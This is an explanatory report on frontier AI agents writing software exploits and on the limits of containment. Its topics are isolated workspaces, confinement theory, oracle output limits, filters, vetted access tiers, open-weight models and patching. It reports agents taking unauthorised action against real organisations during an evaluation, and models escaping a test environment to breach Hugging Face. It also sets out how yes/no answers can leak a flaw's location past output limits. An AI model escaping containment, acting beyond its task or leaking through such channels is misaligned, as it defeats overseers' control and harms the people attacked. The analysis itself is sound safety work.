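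In a military scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines with no defender and none when it faced one. In a company scenario, the defender made the attacker three times slower and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%. A smaller model defending the company network noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker still took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

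These results probably show the defenders at their best. The largest reductions come from the most effective of several defensive strategies, and one strategy gave the defender full control over every machine. A real company might hesitate to give an agent that much control over its servers, because the agent could shut out employees or break something customers need. In addition, most of the researchers work for companies that supply security agents or cyber ranges. Even so, a score from an undefended range doesn't measure how often the same attack would work against an attentive defender.

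### Evidence from live systems

These tests don't show whether criminals or governments have used exploits written with a model's help. To confirm a case, investigators have to show that attackers used an exploit on a real victim and that a model helped write it. The code rarely proves that a model helped, because a model's code can look much like a person's. The attacker's conversation with the model is better evidence, but the company that runs the model has that record and the victim doesn't. If the attackers downloaded a model and ran it on their own computers, there may be no outside record.

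Some activity on real systems is better established. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a security test of a university network with 8,000 machines, in which a group of agents called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten human participants. The test is better evidence about live networks than any simulated range, but it doesn't show that the agents could have evaded a defender trying to stop them. AISI has also disclosed an incident in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. The agents acted without instructions to do so, which is a different problem from an attacker deliberately using a model to write an exploit.

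Other evidence is only indirect. Models may have contributed to the rise in exploited vulnerabilities that ITPro reported, but so may better detection of attacks or a larger supply of flaws. A freely downloadable model can attack a simulated network, so criminals could use it that way, but this doesn't show that they have.

### The work that remains after the exploit

Many attackers need to find vulnerable systems, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and keep their access long enough to find what they want. An isolated agent can prepare for some of these tasks, but it can't find out which real companies run the vulnerable software or observe how their defenders react.

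Agents also seem worse at these later tasks. In Irregular's smaller tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but in only 52% of evasion attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 51% of evasion attempts, so evasion hardly improved, although the other skills did.

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether agents could keep their access to a system they had already broken into. It ran the same 128 tasks with the system's built-in security controls on and off, allowing three attempts at each. Turning the controls on lowered the agents' success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. When a security rule blocked a command, the agents often mistook the refusal for an ordinary error and kept trying slight variations of the command. A better model or harness might correct that mistake fairly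 easily, so success rates with the controls on may rise.

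## Why cutting the network does not contain the result

An agent in an isolated workspace can't find out who uses a flawed photo viewer or send anyone a malicious picture, but the person who gave it the task can do both. OpenAI describes its isolated workspaces as restricting what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. But a file the agent made can still affect the outside world long after the agent stops running.

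### The argument in four premises

Suppose someone wants to break into other people's laptops through the photo viewer and has a capable agent in a workspace with no network. The argument that isolation won't prevent this has four premises:

1. The user can copy the target into the workspace.
2. The agent can check there whether an attack works.
3. The output returns to the user.
4. The user has a network connection.

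If all four are true, isolation limits only the agent's process, not how its output can be used. The agent never contacts a stranger's laptop, but the user still gets a tested picture and a way to email it.

In the Firefox experiment, agents built eight working exploits without internet access, so the first two premises can be true together. The other two are true of most ordinary use, because people run agents to get the results and usually read them on an online computer.

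Isolation means that the user has to attack live systems without the agent's direct help. It doesn't stop the user from trying, though the attack may fail.

Some attackers already seem interested in working this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who tried out agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems. Google's analysts think they wanted to make their exploits more reliable before using them. The analysts don't say whether the test systems were offline, but such practice doesn't require a connection to the victim.

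### Confinement and the flow of information

Computer scientists have studied a related problem since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program. Suppose a company uses an outside supplier's payroll program. The program needs the salary data, and the company wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass the data to the supplier.

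A program that processes salaries can leak them to its supplier even when the obvious routes are blocked. It could save the salaries in a file the supplier can open, or hide a few digits in the bill the supplier receives. It could also alternate between heavy and light work so that another program on the same computer can read the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it is meant to carry information, and the changes in speed a covert channel because they are not.

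The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing the covert channels would slow the system unreasonably, while closing the other channels would add little overhead.

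An isolated workspace could solve all of these problems, and the agent inside could still give an exploit to an attacker. Lampson wanted to stop a program from sending information to any other program "except its caller". In the payroll example, the caller is the company that needs protection, but when someone asks an agent for an exploit, the caller may be the attacker. The confinement rules would then allow the agent to return the exploit to the attacker.

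Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert channels also relies on an honest caller. Under his "masking" rule, the caller decides what the program may put into those channels. The payroll company would keep salaries out of the bill, but an attacker has no reason to keep an exploit out of the agent's report.

An operator can control a program's actions by deciding which files, programs and networks it may use, but controlling the flow of information also requires considering where the results can go afterwards and what people can do with them. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov includes a program's declared outputs among the channels that end-to-end security has to control. Removing the network closes one channel, but information can still leave through the declared output.

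### Systems that only answer questions

Researchers who worry about much more powerful AI have discussed a similar arrangement called an oracle, an AI system confined so thoroughly that it can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) warns that the influence of such systems may be "less limited than naively anticipated".

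The main concern in work on oracle AI is that an oracle will manipulate its readers, perhaps to persuade them to release it. An exploit can cause harm without any manipulation because the user intends to use it. This is true even if the agent answers honestly, does exactly what the user asked and has no goals of its own.

This difference matters for the two safer designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose. In the first, the counterfactual oracle, an automatic system occasionally hides the answer from everyone and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle receives no reward and is off before anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers and does best by answering correctly. But if the question is a request for an exploit, a correct answer is a working exploit, and the automatic system would reward the oracle for producing it.

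The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is more relevant here. Its operators accept only answers from a list they consider safe, or only messages shorter than the shortest one they consider dangerous. In the most extreme version, the oracle can output only yes or no.

### How much information gets out

A 2-kilobyte exploit contains about 16,000 bits and a yes-or-no verdict contains one, so an operator who lets out only the verdict blocks nearly all the information in the exploit. Exploits vary a lot in size, but 2 kilobytes isn't unusually small. Carlini and colleagues mention a central piece of one exploit that was a little over 1,000 bytes long.

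A user could try to get around the limit by asking 16,000 questions, one about each bit of the finished file. At one answer per minute, this would take about 11 days. This would work only if the same file stayed in the workspace, since a new agent would probably write a different exploit. Deleting the workspace after each answer would meet Lampson's first requirement, that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next.

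Deleting the workspace doesn't stop someone from asking about the same flaw again, because the flaw stays in the same place in the program. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possible locations, so *n* answers can single out one location among 2^*n*. Ten answers can identify one file among 1,000, and 19 can identify one line among 387,491, the median line count of the CyberGym projects. Armstrong and O'Rourke note a related danger with two oracles that may each send five bits. Even if each answer is safe alone, the two together can specify any of 1,024 messages.

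| Output | Approximate size | Use to the developer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Shows whether to keep searching | The same |
| One line number | 19 bits | Shows where to look | The same |
| Fingerprint of a secret report | 224 bits | Later proves that the report existed | Almost none |
| 24-word description | 1,200 bits | Helps to reproduce and repair the flaw | Helps to reproduce and exploit it |
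| 2-kilobyte exploit | 16,000 bits | Shows how serious the flaw is and tests the repair | Can attack vulnerable copies |

The size of an output limits how much information it can carry, but is a poor guide to how dangerous that information is. The fingerprints that Carlini and colleagues published for their undisclosed findings are 224 bits long and reveal practically nothing about them. The line number of a flaw is less than a tenth as long and could save an attacker most of the search. It may be enough for an attacker who has another agent that can turn a known flaw into an exploit.

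### What an honest user loses

Suppose the photo viewer's own developer asks the agent to search the program's 1,000 files for a flaw, and the agent may answer only yes or no. If it answers yes and she needs an hour to check each file, she will take about 500 hours on average to find the flaw. The name of the file would reduce this to one hour, but it would save an attacker just as much time.

She also can't tell whether the answer is a false alarm, so she might spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. A picture that crashes the viewer would show her in seconds that the bug is real. She could also open the picture again after her repair to see whether the viewer still crashes.

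A working exploit also helps the honest user, because it shows which flaws to fix first. When Carlini and colleagues wanted exploits from Mythos Preview, they explained in the prompt that these would help them rank the bugs and submit the most serious. This was true, but an attacker could have typed the same words. The honest user and the attacker need largely the same details, so a limit on the output strict enough to stop the attacker will usually make the tool useless for repairs.

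### Where the premises fail

Each of the four premises is false in some cases, and isolation then contains more of the result.

The user can't copy a program that runs only on its owner's servers. This exception doesn't cover all closed-source software. Carlini and colleagues could study closed-source browsers, operating systems and built-in smartphone software offline because the manufacturers give every customer a compiled copy.

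Customers of a cloud service do not get a copy of its software, and its flaws may lie in settings that only its owner can see. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used models to look for configuration mistakes in AISI's own research platform. They could do this because AISI owns the platform. An outsider with an isolated agent could have examined at most any publicly available components that the platform uses.

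The second premise is weakest for flaws that cause no crash, since no general checker exists for mistakes in a program's logic. But a user who has one particular flaw in mind can often write a check for it. The Google report describes criminal hackers who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. The flaw let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login step. This was a logic mistake, because the developer had written in an exception that relied on something it shouldn't have. A crash detector would have missed the flaw, but anyone with a copy of the tool and a test account could check whether the exploit skipped the second step.

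Google's analysts have high confidence that a model helped to find and exploit this flaw. Their published reasons concern the style of the code, which was full of textbook-like explanations and included an invented severity score. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the work the model did or whether the model ran offline. The case also shows that a working exploit doesn't guarantee a successful attack. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in their implementation probably interfered. Google told the software's makers about the flaw, and they released a fix.

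The third premise is false if the system keeps the exploit and returns something less useful, such as a repair. Google's CodeMender uses a model to fix vulnerabilities automatically. But a patch can reveal the flaw, as it did for Xiao and colleagues' agents. A patch for a zero-day in someone else's program could be even more useful to an attacker than a published one, because users can't install a fix that only the attacker has seen.

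A patch-only system therefore works best when the recipient is responsible for the program and will release the patch. Even then, releasing the patch immediately makes the flaw easier to find. A system that returns only a verdict reveals less, but has the drawback for honest users described above.

The fourth premise would be false in a closed laboratory where staff read the agent's results on computers that are also offline and can't take files out. Lampson had a similar rule for programs, which was that if a confined program calls another program the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. Applied to people, the rule would require the operator to confine or trust everyone who receives the output. Few customers would accept being confined. Anthropic chose a version of the trust option for Mythos Preview by limiting who could use it, and Cheng and colleagues write that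 the model's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for the limit.

An exploit can do harm without a network connection. Someone with an ordinary account on a shared computer could bring one in on a memory stick and use it to take full control of that machine.

### Whether the user could have done it alone

One objection is that the output matters little if the user could have produced it without a model. A skilled exploit developer was dangerous before agents existed. The harm a model adds depends on the user, because it is the difference between what that person can do with the model and what they could do without it.

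The best controlled evidence comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people were given three multi-step hacking challenges. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody finished the two harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the effects were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

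Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group, but this difference was also uncertain. AI helped most on the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave beginners some basic knowledge and a reason to continue, rather than doing the attack for them.

By April 2026, agents could carry out the attack itself. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck. People working with a chatbot had mostly failed the harder challenges after eight hours.

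This weakens the objection a lot for novices, though the second test included none. A beginner could probably have typed the same prompts, but might not have managed to install the software or noticed that a process was stuck. Nobody was defending the targets, either. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete exploit by the next morning. They don't report how often this failed, and engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners.

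Some evidence suggests that experienced people gain more from AI agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a competition run by the security-training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker results. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the teams that used agents may have differed from the others in other ways and the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

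For experts, the main gain is in quantity. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. An expert who needed two weeks for each exploit would take 42 weeks to write 21. The model wrote one of the more complicated ones in less than a day for under $2,000. In a few cases it used published exploitation guides. An expert who could have written any one of these exploits probably couldn't have written all of them in time to use them.

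Even if the objection is right, it doesn't make isolation more effective. A user who could have done the work alone gains little from the model with or without a network connection.

### What isolation does prevent

A better objection is that isolation still prevents several kinds of harm. This is true, and they are serious.

An isolated agent can't attack outside systems on its own, because it has no connection to them. This holds even if it misunderstands its task or decides that attacking a stranger's server would help complete it. A person has to take the exploit and use it, and that person may change their mind, fear prosecution or make a mistake, as the criminals in Google's case apparently did.

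Isolation also prevents live probing, in which the agent tests real systems, sees how they respond and adjusts its attack. Google's analysts describe a group with suspected links to China that used agents against a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The agents recorded the systems they discovered and used that record to choose their next tool, with little human oversight. Without a network, the user would have to gather this information and bring it to the agent, which is slower and creates more opportunities to get caught.

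Isolation also limits spread, because an exploit that copies itself to other computers can reach only those on the workspace's internal network. If it damages them, the operator can delete the workspace and start again.

These benefits are smaller when the "user" is another program. Google's analysts examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and then carries out the taps and swipes the model returns. The model needs no access to the phone. If an attacker connects an isolated agent to a similar program that runs its output automatically, no person has a chance to stop the action before it happens.

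Isolation protects only while it works, and it is itself software with flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raises the question of whether such environments can keep containing models as they get better at finding security weaknesses.

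## Safeguards that act on requests, outputs and access

An isolated workspace still returns its results to whoever requested them, so AI companies also try to control which requests a model answers, what it returns and who may use it. If an exploit gets out anyway, fixing the flaw it targets can make it useless.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | What it can stop | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
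| Refusal training | The model's own response | Open requests for harmful help | Refused security work |
| Filters | Requests and answers | Exploit work the model would otherwise do | Interrupted security work |
| Vetted access | The person or organisation applying | Strangers using the strongest models | Paperwork, waiting and monitoring |
| Restricted output | What the user receives | Direct requests for an exploit | Less evidence about each flaw |
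| Faster repair | The vulnerable software | Exploits for flaws already fixed | More updates, and more work for maintainers |

### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. They can also add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. ExploitGym gives a rough idea of how much each safeguard stops. Wang and colleagues ran their main test through access programmes that switched off the filters but couldn't undo the models' training. With training alone, GPT-5.4 refused only 4% of the tasks and GLM-5.1 refused fewer than 3%.

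Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, which had solved 120 tasks without them. The filters blocked the agent before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, the agent averaged 4.4 requests to the model and was still exploring its surroundings, with no progress towards an exploit. Its successful runs without filters averaged 257 requests.

This test used only the benchmark's default instructions. It shows that the filters work well against someone who openly asks for an exploit, but not how well they would work against someone determined to get past them. It covers only one model and one version of one company's filters.

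The test also does not measure how much the filter would hinder honest users. Every task asked for an exploit, so a filter that blocked all messages about security would have done just as well. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, says that anyone can use the company's public models to review code, find vulnerabilities in their own source code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but that filters may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filters block most cybersecurity prompts. This may overstate the blocking, since OpenAI recommends its standard models for code review, patching and threat modelling.

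Restricting exploit development but not the search for flaws leaves a lot of useful work open to everyone. But much of the world's important software is open source, so the company can't easily tell whether someone asking about a piece of code is responsible for it.

A different test checks whether the agent stays within its task. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber an exploitation task with an off-limits service nearby. According to Help Net Security, the model left that service alone in 99.93% of tests, and in all of them when it also had the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This should reassure companies worried about their agent attacking the wrong machine, but an agent that stays within its task can still be misused by someone who lies about which machines it may attack.

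### Who gets access to the strongest models

Since honest users and attackers can send the same request, a company needs evidence from outside the conversation to tell them apart.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for an exploit in nearly the same words, and ten of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of these requests stops nine attackers and 891 honest users. A vetting process that approves 900 of the honest users and one attacker also stops nine attackers, but only 90 honest users. This hypothetical example shows why a company might combine filtering with vetting. Cheng and colleagues write that vetting lets Anthropic block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off defenders.

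Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added 150 organisations, some in power, water and healthcare, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

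Since October, anyone who meets the conditions can apply. The table combines the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of December 2026 with those in OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak Access. (Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team does the same while imitating a real attacker.)

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | What they receive |
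|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | The same models with fewer blocks still |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same models, for the highest-risk techniques |
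| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, checking flaws and patches | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | GPT-5.6 Cyber and fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, an individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with security certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews within two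 weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing move to this tier without applying again. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. It also considers whether someone could legally force an organisation to hand over its access.

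Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in all three tiers, and it normally keeps customers' data so it can look for misuse. Organisations need separate approval to use the models on a client's behalf. OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak access and leaves the reduced refusals off by default.

Vetting can also fail after a user is correctly approved, because a criminal may steal the account. To guard against this, OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key, and Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to run background checks and keep control of the devices their staff use.

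None of this shows how well vetting works. The programme rules give no figures for how many applicants the companies reject, how many of the rejected applicants are honest, or how often approved users misuse the models. The best evidence is indirect. Both companies now offer exploit development to outside organisations, which suggests that they consider the risk acceptable, though they also earn money from offering it.

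Access has widened quickly. In April, about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By December, independent bug hunters could apply to use a newer Mythos model, although with more safeguards than apply to professional red teams.

### When a defender needs an exploit

Niels Provos needed a working exploit to rate his 18-year-old library flaw "critical", but the model refused to build one. In his post for APNIC, he writes that he could still show that an attacker could defeat address randomisation. He considered this enough to rate the flaw high-severity, one level below critical.

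A one-level difference in a flaw's rating can matter a great deal to a maintainer with hundreds of reports, who uses the rating to help decide which flaw to repair first. If the rating is too low, users stay vulnerable for longer.

The new tiers only partly solve this. Anthropic's Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. Daybreak Red is also closed to individuals. A volunteer who maintains an important library alone may therefore be unable to get help that a penetration-testing firm can buy. How much this matters depends on how much the companies allow as "validation" before they treat it as exploit development.

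Provos argues that such restrictions handicap defenders. He writes that well-resourced attackers can avoid usage policies and access lists by using uncensored models that anyone can download. He compares models with earlier security tools, such as the fuzzer AFL and the attack toolkit Metasploit. People worried about those tools too, and eventually responded by giving them to defenders.

The comparison is limited because a model can write exploits itself, including for new flaws. AFL finds crashes but leaves a person to write the exploit, and Metasploit's ready-made exploits are mostly for flaws that are already public. Provos's argument about attackers also assumes that downloadable models are nearly as good as restricted ones. If they are much worse, restrictions keep something valuable from attackers as well as defenders. Provos has a stake in the question because his software is meant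 for defenders who use downloadable models.

Another complaint is about the power AI companies hold. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Defenders who are turned down can reapply, but the company still decides. OpenAI also weighs how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favours large, established firms.

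Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to the model, because a malicious user can then try to steer it, and that the risk is much lower if users receive only a particular kind of output, such as a patch or a security alert. For example, a company can have Claude Mythos 5 scan its code through a product called Claude Security. The company receives a list of flaws with their type, severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, but it can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit.

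This helps a company that mainly wants to repair its own software. It would have been less useful to Provos, who already knew about his flaw and needed proof of how serious it was. A patch can still reveal the flaw to an attacker, though Anthropic says the product is for code the customer owns.

### Models that anyone can download

A company can filter requests only if they pass through its servers. Developers of open-weight models publish their models' parameters, so anyone with powerful enough hardware can run a copy without the developer seeing their requests. AISI explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access. Refusal training stays in the downloaded model, but users can often reverse it. The developer also can't withdraw a model once people have copied it.

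Even unmodified, recent open-weight models have safeguards that do little against hacking requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help agents develop exploits. Kimi K3 would too, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company that hosts such a model for others can still add filters, and some users depend on a host. Provos, for example, ran GLM 5.1 on the servers of the model's developer.

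Restrictions on the best closed models therefore mainly delay wider access to similar capabilities. To estimate the delay, AISI compared two leading open-weight models with closed models in July 2026. It used 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones. It concluded that the open-weight models performed like the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

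| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the strongest closed models at hacking when it came out, so DeepSeek probably lagged the strongest ones by more than seven months on the simulated network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

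A lower price partly makes up for lower ability. On the short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though this helps only if DeepSeek V4-Pro has some chance of succeeding.

On the hardest exploits, the strongest closed models may have no open-weight equal. Kimi K3, which came out later in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code through any of the 41 V8 flaws, while the strongest closed models in the comparison did so through 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the newest closed models.

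Z.AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August after two extra weeks of safety testing. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. The article doesn't specify the version of Mythos or the kind of test. If it was Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 nearly matched that restricted model on this measure about four months after Anthropic announced it. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at that level to become widely available in six to twelve months.

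Other measurements make the gap look larger. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3, like GLM-5.2, seems closer to the best closed models on short tasks than on long attacks. NIST estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate of six to seven months on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

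Closed models can improve a lot during the lag, so its length in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the lag stays at four to seven months, defenders have roughly that long after Astra's release before people can download a model that does the same.

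### Repairing flaws before attackers use them

Fixing a vulnerability works whichever model an attacker uses. For example, once everyone has updated a photo viewer, a malicious picture made for the old version is useless, even if the attacker made it with a downloaded model running without filters.

There are too many flaws to patch quickly. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of Mythos Preview's findings. The Linux maintainers were faster after OpenAI's run in October, but at the rate of the first ten days, they would need about five months to repair all 948 root-access flaws. That is as long as closed models' lead over open-weight ones. The five-month estimate is rough because more patches were already on the way and the remaining flaws may be harder to fix.

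Models can write many of the patches. OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Factory continuously scans a customer's code, investigates possible flaws and prepares patches for people to review. Claude Security also requires a person to approve every patch. This review takes time but is hard to avoid, because some patches stop a crash without fixing the flaw. Models can already repair most known flaws when they start with a crashing input. Reviewing, releasing and installing patches takes longer than writing them, so writing is probably no longer the main bottleneck.

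Volunteers do much of this work for open-source software. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and is offering another $35 million in usage credits through its Defender Advantage Fund. Maintainers can use the credits to generate more patches with a model, but the credits don't fund the time needed to read them.

Faster releases shorten the patch gap. If developers finish fixes at random times and include each one in the next update, the average wait is half the interval between updates, or about 15 days with monthly updates and three and a half with weekly ones. Mozilla has roughly moved from monthly to weekly updates for Firefox, but three and a half days is still much longer than Mythos Preview needed for its Firefox exploits. The project could close most of the remaining gap by keeping the fix private until the update is ready, although that is difficult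 for developers who work in public.

Fixing every flaw that one model can find doesn't make a program safe from the next model. Mozilla had already strengthened Firefox with the help of several generations of models when GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla has fixed many of them, some with patches that the model proposed. Models of similar strength also miss different flaws. If defenders had repaired only the ExploitGym flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit, GPT-5.5 could still have exploited 29 others.

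Memory-safe languages, which check memory boundaries automatically, avoid part of this race. A photo viewer written in such a language would reject the oversized picture or stop with an error, even if its programmer had forgotten to compare the two sizes. But rewriting old software is slow and can introduce new mistakes. It also doesn't fix other kinds of errors, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in. Errors unrelated to memory accounted for roughly two thirds of attackers' zero-days in the count by Charrier and colleagues.
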